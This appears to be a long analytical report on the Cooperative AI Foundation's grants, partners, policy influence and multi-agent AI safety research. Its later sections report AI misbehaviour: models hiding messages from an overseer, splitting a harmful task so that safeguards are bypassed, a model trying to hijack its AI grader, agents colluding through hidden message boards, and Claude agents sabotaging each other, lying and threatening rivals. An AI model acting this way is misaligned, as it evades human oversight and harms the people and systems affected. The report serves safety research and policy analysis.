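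FLAIR no longer looks dependent on the foundation. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page on Jakob Foerster, he still leads the lab and has won a European Research Council grant and research awards from JPMorgan and Amazon. An undated page on his personal website says he divides his time equally between Oxford and Meta's AI laboratory. The foundation's post helped a new group grow faster, but Foerster had developed its central idea three years earlier and would probably have pursued it anyway.

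### Washington, MIT, Toronto and Johns Hopkins

The University of Washington has received more of the foundation's money than its reputation in the field might suggest. At Washington, Natasha Jaques shares one grant with Sergey Levine of Berkeley, and Max Kleiman-Weiner has another. Jaques also advises the foundation, which says she is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. A tally of university and company researchers could therefore count her twice.

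MIT's grant paid for the Melting Pot contest and a set of test scenarios. It was not meant to establish a laboratory.

Toronto and Johns Hopkins received none of the 17 published grants. Their main connection to the foundation is Gillian Hadfield, who chairs its board and moved from Toronto to Johns Hopkins while serving as a trustee. Shared people are weak evidence of an institution's interest, because the connection can leave with the person. Toronto has kept some connection to the field and hosted the 2026 summer school.

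### Google DeepMind before and after the foundation

Google DeepMind researchers wrote much of the foundation's agenda before the foundation existed, so at the beginning ideas moved from the company to the charity.

Their relationship has since become closer. Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind hold two of the foundation's five board seats. Three of the foundation's seven listed advisers, Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Jaques, also work there. The company developed Melting Pot and Concordia, the software for the foundation's two contests, and released both for anyone to use.

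This software may be the company's most useful contribution. A university group can write a simple game in an afternoon, but a library of tested environments takes a team of engineers much longer. A shared library also makes results easier to compare. The drawback is that DeepMind's engineers decide which situations are easy to study, and researchers tend to choose those.

In June 2026 Google DeepMind began to fund outside research on multi-agent safety through a joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation and others. Its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that most safety tests examine one model at a time, although groups of agents can behave in ways that nobody would predict from the individual agents. The partners expect millions of agents from different organisations to negotiate and trade with each other soon, and write that "no single lab can solve multi-agent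 safety alone".

They also write that for the past decade they have concentrated on making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. Google DeepMind had employed many of the leading researchers on cooperation for years, but their work was evidently not at the centre of its safety effort. The company's commitment to these questions has grown, but it now uses the name "cooperative AI" less. In the announcement, the subject is "multi-agent AI safety", and the word "cooperative" appears only in the foundation's name.

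### Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

The other large AI companies are connected to the foundation mainly through individuals. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were founding trustees but have since left the board. The foundation's website lists Noam Brown of OpenAI as an adviser and Akbir Khan of Anthropic as an affiliate.

None of the three companies is a partner in the 2026 call, but all three have put money into a different pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the three companies founded with Google, lists all four as supporters in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund's charitable donors include Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

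That fund has about as much money as the multi-agent call but a much broader purpose. It supports research on the responsible development of the most advanced models and independent tests of what they can do. A company could give generously to it without being interested in how agents from different companies interact. The fund is therefore evidence that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic will pay for outside safety research, but not that they have taken up cooperative AI.

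A pooled fund can also run into trouble when the organisation managing it closes. Four of the world's richest technology companies backed this fund, but the Meridian Institute, the much smaller nonprofit that first managed the money, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

The foundation expects companies to neglect the harm that their agents and a competitor's cause together. Three of the largest companies were absent from the joint call, which is consistent with that view but only weakly supports it, because they may have had other reasons to stay out or may do such work in-house.

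### The $10 million call

The foundation launched the call on 11 June 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported it. Schmidt Sciences, a research philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, manages the applications.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for an exploratory project, or between $300,000 and $1 million for a larger one, over one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000 each. Universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could lead a project, but companies could join only as partners.

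The call's four areas all concern agents that work for different principals. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners suggest many questions in each, including these:

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Test environments | Can small, cheap models stand in for the most advanced ones in large simulations? |
| The science of agent networks | Can researchers predict when a growing population of agents will suddenly change its behaviour? |
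| Agent infrastructure | How can an agent prove its identity if anyone can copy, modify or merge it? |
| Oversight and control | How can investigators trace a failure back to the agent, or the handover between agents, that caused it? |

The partners emphasize test environments, because progress in the other areas is hard to measure without them. They want simulations in which advanced agents interact over long periods with realistic tools, memories and budgets.

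Many of the foundation's past projects would not qualify under the partners' criteria. The partners exclude AI that helps people cooperate, which rules out work like Ariel Procaccia's on collective decisions and Finale Doshi-Velez's on humanitarian negotiations. They also exclude purely policy-oriented research, such as the Stockholm institute's study of international security. "Toy systems", including repeated games like the one in the M-FOS experiments, are excluded unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents that use language and tools.

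The call nevertheless draws on the theory. The partners cite Conitzer and Oesterheld, and ask for ways to make credible commitments by delegating to agents whose code others can check, which is the idea behind the two charitable funds. The partners are especially interested in defences against threats, and in commitments that bind each side only if the other is bound too, which would be more useful for making promises than for coercion.

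The call addresses dual-use research more directly in its research agenda than in its selection criteria. The agenda excludes projects that mainly make agents more capable, even at cooperating, without a clear safety purpose. The partners add that a safety analysis written as an afterthought will not make such a project eligible. This rule is stricter than the foundation's own principle of differential progress.

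Applications closed in August, and the partners planned to announce their decisions in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation had posted no awards on its blog by late October. Until the awards appear, the call is evidence of what the partners want to fund, but little evidence of whether enough good researchers want to do that work. The foundation could not find enough fundable proposals in 2024, so the partners may not spend the full $10 million.

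According to the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners, Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects through a series of one-year awards, each depending on progress, so even successful applicants may not have all their money guaranteed. It can pay more in advance where a university needs this to hire a researcher. Yearly reviews protect the funder from wasting money, but they may push researchers towards work that shows results within twelve months.

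### Two arguments behind the call

The partners name the foundation's report on multi-agent risks as an inspiration, along with two papers from Google DeepMind and ARIA that start from different concerns.

Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety" considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might first appear as a network of more limited systems. Together these systems can do what none of them can do alone, because each has different skills, tools, data and memory. Many researchers instead picture AGI as a single, very powerful system.

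If AGI arrives as a group of agents working together, testing models one by one could miss it. For example, one agent might be able to search scientific papers, another to write software and a third to order supplies. Each might pass a safety test because it couldn't carry out a dangerous project alone. Together, they could divide the project into harmless-looking steps and complete it. No single company would have built a dangerous system, and regulators wouldn't know which one to inspect.

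The strength of this argument depends on how much limited agents gain by working together. If one advanced model can soon do everything a network of them can, testing individual models will catch most of the danger. But very capable models can form networks too, in which case safety tests would have to cover both individual models and networks.

In its "Scaling Trust" thesis, ARIA argues that agents will need to make agreements with strangers as they take on more tasks in the digital and physical worlds. If they cannot check each other's identity or promises, they will need an intermediary that both sides trust, most likely a large platform. ARIA wants to build tools that let agents make secure contracts directly and in large numbers. It expects this to make new kinds of coordination possible and to keep power spread among many parties.

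The two papers are partly in tension, because better tools for contracts would make it easier for agents to form the large, capable networks that worry Google DeepMind. Agents could use a secure contract to collude as readily as to trade. Combining the two approaches in one call makes sense because the people who build the contracts need to know which kinds of groups they are making possible.

### ARIA's own programme

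ARIA has put far more money into its Scaling Trust programme than the joint call offers. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a budget of nearly £50 million, about four times the foundation's original $15 million commitment. ARIA's teams are building open-source tools that let agents deal with each other securely, and the agency plans an "Arena" competition in which agents and tools will face deliberate attacks.

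In the first group of projects, Martin Kleppmann at Cambridge and Martin Pompéry at the SINE Foundation are setting up a centre for cryptographic trust. Amanda Prorok, also at Cambridge, is working on watermarks in robots' movements, so that others can verify which program controls a robot. Two other teams are doing theoretical work on whether AI can keep secrets by design and whether models can learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer.

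Dovetail, Samuele Marro's project at the Institute for Decentralized AI, comes closest to the foundation's interests. It is about automatically designing *protocols*, the rules by which agents exchange messages and reach agreements. People who design protocols usually know in advance who will use them and for what, but agents that meet for the first time may need a suitable one immediately. The institute works on this cooperative AI problem with public money and received none of the foundation's 17 published grants.

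ARIA is probably the best evidence that people outside the foundation's circle care about these questions. No trustee or adviser of the foundation works there, and its budget does not depend on the foundation or its funder. But its researchers come largely from cryptography and computer security, and they treat cooperation mainly as a problem of verification. Cryptography can prove that an agent signed a contract, but not whether the contract was fair or whether one side signed under threat.

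The foundation's other recent link with a British public body is its new chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, who came from the UK AI Security Institute. The appointment brought expertise to the foundation, but it does not show that the institute has adopted the foundation's agenda.

### Companies and the study of their own products

Cooperative AI researchers have good reasons to work with companies. They need access to the most advanced models, and the joint call requires them to study realistic agents. Companies also have records of how agents behave with real customers, which would help researchers check whether their simulations are accurate. Researchers who ignore commercial systems may stay independent, but their work may be out of date by the time they publish it.

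The danger is that companies will influence which faults researchers look for in their products. In the joint call, the partners consider the applications together, and whichever partner funds a project may attach further conditions. Google DeepMind can therefore have a say in who studies systems like its own, even if no one suppresses a result.

Besides policy research, the partners exclude technical work on "agentic inequality and power concentration", the risk that some people or companies will have much better agents than others. They describe this as a separate agenda, and excluding it is a reasonable way to keep a $10 million fund focused. However, the interests of Google and the public could easily differ on this subject. Researchers who think that control by a few companies is the main danger of a multi-agent world will have to find funding elsewhere.

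The partners also prefer infrastructure projects that test and strengthen existing systems over attempts to replace them, because established systems are hard to dislodge. Their example is A2A, a protocol for communication between agents that Google introduced in 2025. They also criticise such protocols as designed more for usefulness than for security. Research that exposes serious flaws in A2A would therefore fit the call, though researchers who want to build a rival would have a harder time.

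There are some safeguards. Schmidt Sciences manages the process, companies cannot lead projects, and researchers whom Schmidt Sciences funds normally keep the rights to their work. Every partner except ARIA has an obvious connection to Google, however, which reduces the independence that having several funders should in principle provide. Google DeepMind and Google.org belong to the same company, Schmidt Sciences gets its money from Google's former chief executive, and two of the foundation's five trustees work at Google DeepMind.

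The field benefits from Google DeepMind's researchers and software, and the company's involvement does not mean that the research will be biased. But the foundation is supposed to fund work that companies neglect, and it can do that most credibly when it does not need a company's agreement. Keeping some grants outside the joint call would help, especially for research on market power, law and faults that companies would prefer not to publicise. When the partners announce the awards, they could publish how much each partner paid and whether Google DeepMind's staff helped to choose projects that test Google's agents.

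## How the field's size and focus changed

Cooperative AI has grown since 2021, but how much depends on what one counts. Researchers began by training agents to cooperate in games, and many now study language-model agents and the harm that can follow when agents working for different people or companies interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped define this newer subject, but it is much less clear that the foundation caused the field's growth.

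### What counts as the field

| What one counts | Main bias |
|---|---|
| Papers that use the name "cooperative AI" | Misses people who do the same work under another name |
| Papers on the same questions | Depends heavily on the search terms |
| Full-time researchers | Most people in the field also work on other things |
| Money | Misses salaries that companies and universities pay |
| Organisations | Gives a single researcher the same weight as a large laboratory |

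A search of titles for "cooperative AI" would miss *Cooperate or Collapse* (the GovSim paper) and most of what Google DeepMind now calls "multi-agent AI safety". A search for "cooperative" and "multi-agent" together would return too many papers because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, much AI research on cooperation deals only with agents that share a single goal. The foundation gives that problem low priority.

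Counting citations of the 2020 founding paper avoids the problem of names but has its own biases. Some papers cite it in the introduction and then address a different topic. Others work on its questions but cite newer sources, such as the foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks. A fairer measure would be the number of new papers each year that cite either document, with each paper counted once.

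The yearly figures easiest to check come from the foundation and mostly describe its own programmes. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Year | NeurIPS workshop or contest | PhD fellowship applications, by cohort | Research grants starting that year | Posts on the foundation's blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35 papers | – | $711,000 | 0 |
| 2022 | – | – | None listed | 1 |
| 2023 | 117 teams | – | $906,000 | 0 |
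| 2024 | 197 people | – | $1,879,000 | 3 |
| 2025 | – | 150 or 177 | At least $196,000 | 12 |
| 2026 | – | 240 | – | 13 by 9 September |

The field's growth rate cannot be calculated from these figures. The NeurIPS column mixes counts of papers, teams and people, so it doesn't show a trend. The fellowship figures are comparable with each other, but they cover only two years, when interest in AI careers was rising everywhere, and the foundation has published two different totals for the first year. The grants column covers only the 17 awards that the foundation had described by July 2025, so the apparent fall in 2025 means little. Blog posts quadrupled in 2025, but the foundation planned to hire a communications officer that year, which may explain the increase.

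The table also leaves out almost everything that happened without the foundation, including ARIA's programme, which is far larger than all the grants listed. The arrival of funders like ARIA is better evidence of the field's growth than any column in the table.

Researchers could count cooperative AI papers more reliably by reading a random sample of each year's multi-agent papers and applying a written definition. If 10 of 200 sampled papers met the definition in a year with 4,000 multi-agent papers, the best estimate would be 200 cooperative AI papers. The true number could easily be anywhere from about 100 to 360, so a sample this small would reveal a tenfold rise but might miss a doubling.

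A headcount would need a similar rule for people who work on the subject part-time. The 2025 report on multi-agent risks has 44 authors. If each spent a tenth of their working time on such questions, together they would equal between four and five full-time researchers.

### From training agents to studying them

Until recently, most multi-agent research dealt with pure cooperation or pure competition. Researchers also developed methods for mixed-motive settings, including opponent shaping and letting agents pay each other for good behaviour. But Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that these methods still worked only for fairly simple agents and environments, and that nobody had really transferred them to language-model agents.

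Many of the methods also assume that one designer controls the training. A laboratory that trains every agent in a game can change their rewards until they cooperate. When rival companies build the agents, nobody can ensure that they all use the same learning algorithm or are rewarded for each other's results. Researchers then have to ask how agents trained by others will behave, and which rules, tests or contracts would make them safer.

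Language models have also changed which problems are hard. Getting agents to develop a way of communicating used to be a research subject in itself, but language models can already talk to each other. The incentive to hide or distort information remains, and better language skills do not solve the problem it creates. For example, a buyer has no reason to believe a seller who says a used car is in good condition, even if it is true, because the seller of a bad car would make the same claim.

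Dafoe and colleagues organised their 2020 research agenda largely around the abilities agents need to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues organised their 2025 agenda around the ways groups of agents fail, and drew on computer security and the study of complex systems as well as game theory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's only blog post from 2022 is about opponent shaping, while its posts from August and September 2026 include ones on governance, safety incidents and cooperation among language-model agents.

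Training several agents together has since returned as a commercial technique. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how AI companies train language-model agents to assist a coordinating agent. Anderson, a research strategist at the foundation, expects this training to become more common and more complex. Some older research on learning agents may therefore become useful again, if researchers can make it work for much larger models.

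### The 2025 report and its authors

The foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, its first technical report, on 19 February 2025. The report is 96 pages long, according to Teesside University's record of it. Its 44 authors are Hammond, six organisers, 24 major and minor contributors, and 13 advisers.

Seven of the report's 44 authors listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Eleven had worked for the foundation, sat on its board or shared in one of its 17 published grants. The report states that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim.

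"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" identifies three failure modes based on whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same thing but their actions do not fit together. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of moving right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows that a common goal does not guarantee coordination, but not how often real cars would get in each other's way, because the researchers built the conflict into the training.

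Conflict is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. The definition covers wasted opportunities as well as wars, so two countries that both hoard their medical supplies are in conflict. A military example comes from a study in which language models controlled eight simulated countries. All five models tested escalated in some way, even when the simulation started neutral and peaceful options were available.

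Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. From 2017, many German petrol stations began to use software that adjusts prices automatically. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose by 28%. Researchers who studied the stations consider this strong evidence that the programs had learned to keep prices high. Such programs can learn to collude without being told to, because they can discover by trial and error that price wars are unprofitable.

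Language models could also collude by hiding messages in ordinary text. In one study, GPT-4 got a secret message past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Both models are now very old, but the increase from one to the other matters more than the exact figures.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" predicts that miscoordination will become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning. It does not predict the same for conflict and collusion, because a more capable agent may also be better at threatening a rival or fixing prices. This is one of the stronger arguments for the foundation's preference for research on agents with different objectives.

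### Seven ways for things to go wrong

The authors also identify seven *risk factors*, which are mechanisms that can lead to any of the failure modes.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and have reasons to mislead each other | A trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | A small change in one place alters the whole group | A malicious instruction spreads between agents like a computer worm |
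| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad habits | Cooperation failed to evolve among language-model agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a loop | The "flash crash" in the American stock market in 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot rely on promises, or bind themselves to dangerous threats | Automated systems for military retaliation |
| Emergent agency | A group can do what none of its members can | Two models together wrote harmful code that neither would write alone |
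| Multi-agent security | Attackers have more targets and more ways to combine their tools | A model tried to manipulate the AI system that was grading it |

An attacker split a task between the two models in the sixth row. The difficult, harmless-looking parts went to a highly capable model that refused harmful requests, and the harmful parts went to a weaker model with few safeguards. The combination of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 produced vulnerable code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone.

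The last example is one of the paper's own experiments. The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents, which mentioned that certain phrases can hijack a language model. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. The model tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another AI system, but never when told that it was human. The researchers had supplied the trick, but the model inferred when it would be useful.

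### What the authors recommend

The paper's recommendations cover evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. The most practical is for developers to test agents together with other agents before release. This is hard to arrange because each company would have to let competitors examine an unreleased product. The paper suggests that governments or industry bodies could help companies coordinate.

They also recommend identification for agents, ways to undo what agents have done, and secure communication protocols. They expect companies to build some of these tools on their own, since an agent that can talk to other agents is easier to sell. Companies have less reason to pay for monitoring and incident reports, so these may need public funding.

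Legal responsibility is a harder problem. Suppose two companies' agents together cause a loss that neither company intended or could reasonably have expected. A court might find neither company liable. If it held both liable, it would still have to decide how much each should pay. The authors suggest that existing rules on shared liability could help divide the payment, but only after lawmakers or courts have settled whether the companies are liable at all.

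The report is more useful for identifying risks than for ranking them. It states that its seven risk factors overlap and that researchers still need ways to find out how likely and severe the risks are. It also leaves out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems, so a government could not use it alone to decide whether a particular system is worth its risks.

### Who used the report

Lawyers, policy researchers and computer scientists soon drew on the report. *Multi agent risks ready not!*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, presents the report's argument to a business audience, although it attributes the report to the "Cooperative AI Institute". *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on how to audit groups of agents for collusion, cites the report alongside several newer studies of the same problem.

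*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief by Nugteren published by Mila, a Canadian AI institute, draws on it. The brief repeats the result about vulnerable code and calls the two models "independently safe". But Hammond and colleagues specify that the Llama model was jailbroken, meaning someone had already bypassed its safeguards. The result is still worrying, but it does not show that two properly protected models become dangerous together.

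Governments have also begun to write about the subject. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) has a chapter on why a group of agents needs different governance from a single agent. The report draws on consultations with people in industry about current practice. It is evidence of public interest in the subject, whether or not the foundation inspired it.

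### The EU Code of Practice

The foundation's most specific claim of influence is that the people writing the EU's Code of Practice adopted a majority of its additions on multi-agent risk to the Code's list of risks. The Code is voluntary and sets out one way for companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models to comply with the EU's AI Act. In 2024 the foundation presented a shortened draft of its report to the people writing the Code and joined the working groups on classifying and reducing risks.

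The drafts largely support this. RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, a law firm's summary of the first draft, mentions dangerous tendencies such as bias and misalignment but nothing about multiple agents. This is only weak evidence, because a short summary could have left them out. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists three relevant sources of risk: "colluding" with other AI systems, "mis-coordination or conflict" with them, and interactions with them generally. The Commission's final version, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (July 2025), keeps all three.

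Collusion, miscoordination and conflict are exactly the failure modes in the foundation's report, so the foundation very likely influenced the wording. The match is not proof, because the drafters had received nearly 430 submissions by the time of the first draft, according to the European Commission, and others may have asked for the same thing. The foundation does not list its proposed additions next to its claim that a majority went in, so outsiders cannot check it.

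The practical effect is smaller than the claim might suggest. The final Code names four risks that every signatory has to consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The multi-agent items are on a separate, much longer list of possible *sources* of risk. Companies must consider that list when they look for risks, but the Code's appendix on model evaluations does not require them to test several models together. The appendix does require tests to match how people are expected to use the model, so testing could indirectly involve other agents.

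The second draft suggests why multi-agent risks did not make the main list. The drafters preferred risks that a company could assess by itself and that some companies already knew how to assess. A developer can test whether its model helps someone write malicious software, but it cannot easily test how the model will behave among competitors' agents, which is the problem the foundation wants researchers to solve.

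The Code also applies to few companies. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But many of the agents that other businesses sell run on those developers' models, so even a weak duty could affect a large part of the market.

European rules on AI incidents may leave a larger gap. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents for assuming that one agent causes one failure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) argues for monitoring whole groups of agents, because some incidents have no single point of failure. For example, if a hundred agents run by different companies each make a small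 mistake that adds to the same shortage, each company's incident may be too minor to report.

### The 2026 memo and three incidents

In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, held a workshop in Paris for 40 experts on law, policy, ethics and technology. The foundation's *New Memo* (2026) groups the resulting proposals into five tasks: identify agents, evaluate them together, monitor them continuously, report incidents early, and reward responsible behaviour. Rewarding responsible behaviour could involve insurance, liability rules or the standards governments set when they buy software.

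Most of these ideas appear in the 2025 report, so the memo's main contribution is a shorter agenda for governments and companies. It is still only a proposal, and its influence on policy would be easier to claim if a regulator or a large buyer of AI systems adopted one of the five measures.

A week before the memo appeared, Anderson argued that three recent incidents had borne out the foundation's warnings.

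| Incident | What the agents did together |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Used file names as a hidden message board and shared ways to break in |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a UK government test | Coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories |
| A hacking group used Anthropic's Claude for espionage | Carried out harmless-looking parts of an attack, which one agent had divided among the others |

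The espionage case fits the 2025 report best, because the hackers got past safeguards by splitting up a harmful task. The OpenAI case is harder to interpret. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were already taking part, which suggests that bad behaviour can spread. But OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse. Anderson also thinks agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group may therefore have made the agents' misconduct more effective without causing it.

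All three incidents involved agents run by one organisation, and none involved a dispute between agents with different principals, which is the foundation's main concern. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* acknowledges that most current multi-agent systems are teams under one operator. The incidents are good evidence that collusion deserves study, but they add little to the case that agents working for rival companies will come into conflict.

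An experiment by Anthropic comes closer. Its researchers put several Claude agents to work on the same software and told them to translate it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some sabotaged the others with increasingly aggressive self-copying malware. In a separate simulated business contest, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic traced this to particular kinds of training, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without them. Developers may therefore have considerable power to prevent such conflicts if they look for them.

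### Did the foundation cause the growth?

The field may have grown because the foundation's grants, events and training drew people in, or because companies began to sell language-model agents, which made the subject urgent for everyone. Either cause would have led to growth after 2023, so the growth alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

The timing mostly supports the rival explanation. The foundation started funding language-model research only in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Hammond and colleagues themselves attribute the spread of multi-agent systems to technical progress, publicity and the advantage that autonomous agents give their users. But the foundation began its report early. In a talk on the unfinished work, Hammond said that few such systems existed yet. The foundation seems to have prepared for a demand that arose from other causes.

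A better test would compare topics that the foundation funded with topics that it did not.

| | Commercial agents made the topic urgent | Commercial agents made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| **The foundation funded it** | Negotiation between language models | The theory of shared intentions |
| **The foundation did not fund it** | How reliably a single agent uses software tools | Agents that play two-player board games |

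If commercial agents caused the growth, both topics in the left-hand column should have grown quickly. If the foundation's money mattered, each topic in the top row should have grown faster than the one below it. The right-hand column is the better test of the foundation's effect, because commercial demand cannot easily explain a difference between its two topics.

In an invented example, papers on a funded topic rise from 50 a year to 300, while papers on a similar unfunded topic rise from 100 to 500. If the funded topic had also grown fivefold, it would have reached 250 papers a year, so the foundation could claim credit for about 50 of the 300. Even with real numbers, this estimate could be too high or too low. The foundation may have chosen topics that were about to grow anyway, which would make it look more effective than it was. Its students may also have moved to unfunded topics, which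 would make it look less effective.

The share of papers by people the foundation has funded or trained would also help. On the 2025 report, 11 of the 44 authors had connections to the foundation, but this is a poor guide to the field because the foundation organised the project. Across the whole field, a falling share would mean that most newcomers had arrived without the foundation's money. That would fit the commercial explanation, but it would also fit successful field-building, which aims to attract people the funder does not have to pay. To tell the two apart, researchers could check whether the newcomers had studied with funded researchers, written papers with them or attended the foundation's events.

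Some of the work that the foundation did not fund clearly did not depend on it. Economists were publishing studies of collusion between pricing algorithms by 2020, before the foundation existed. ARIA's programme would probably have gone ahead without the foundation too.

Commercial demand is also only part of the explanation. In August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in the safety documents that developers publish with their models: some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, and the simulated business contest. By then, companies had been selling agents for well over a year. If demand alone produced safety research, these documents should contain more of it. This supports the foundation's view that companies neglect the subject, but it also means the foundation has not yet changed how most of them test their models.

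The foundation's influence is easiest to trace in the EU Code. It took part in the drafting, and the final text contains the foundation's three failure modes. The working groups' leaders could presumably say who proposed including them and whether anyone else had asked for them.
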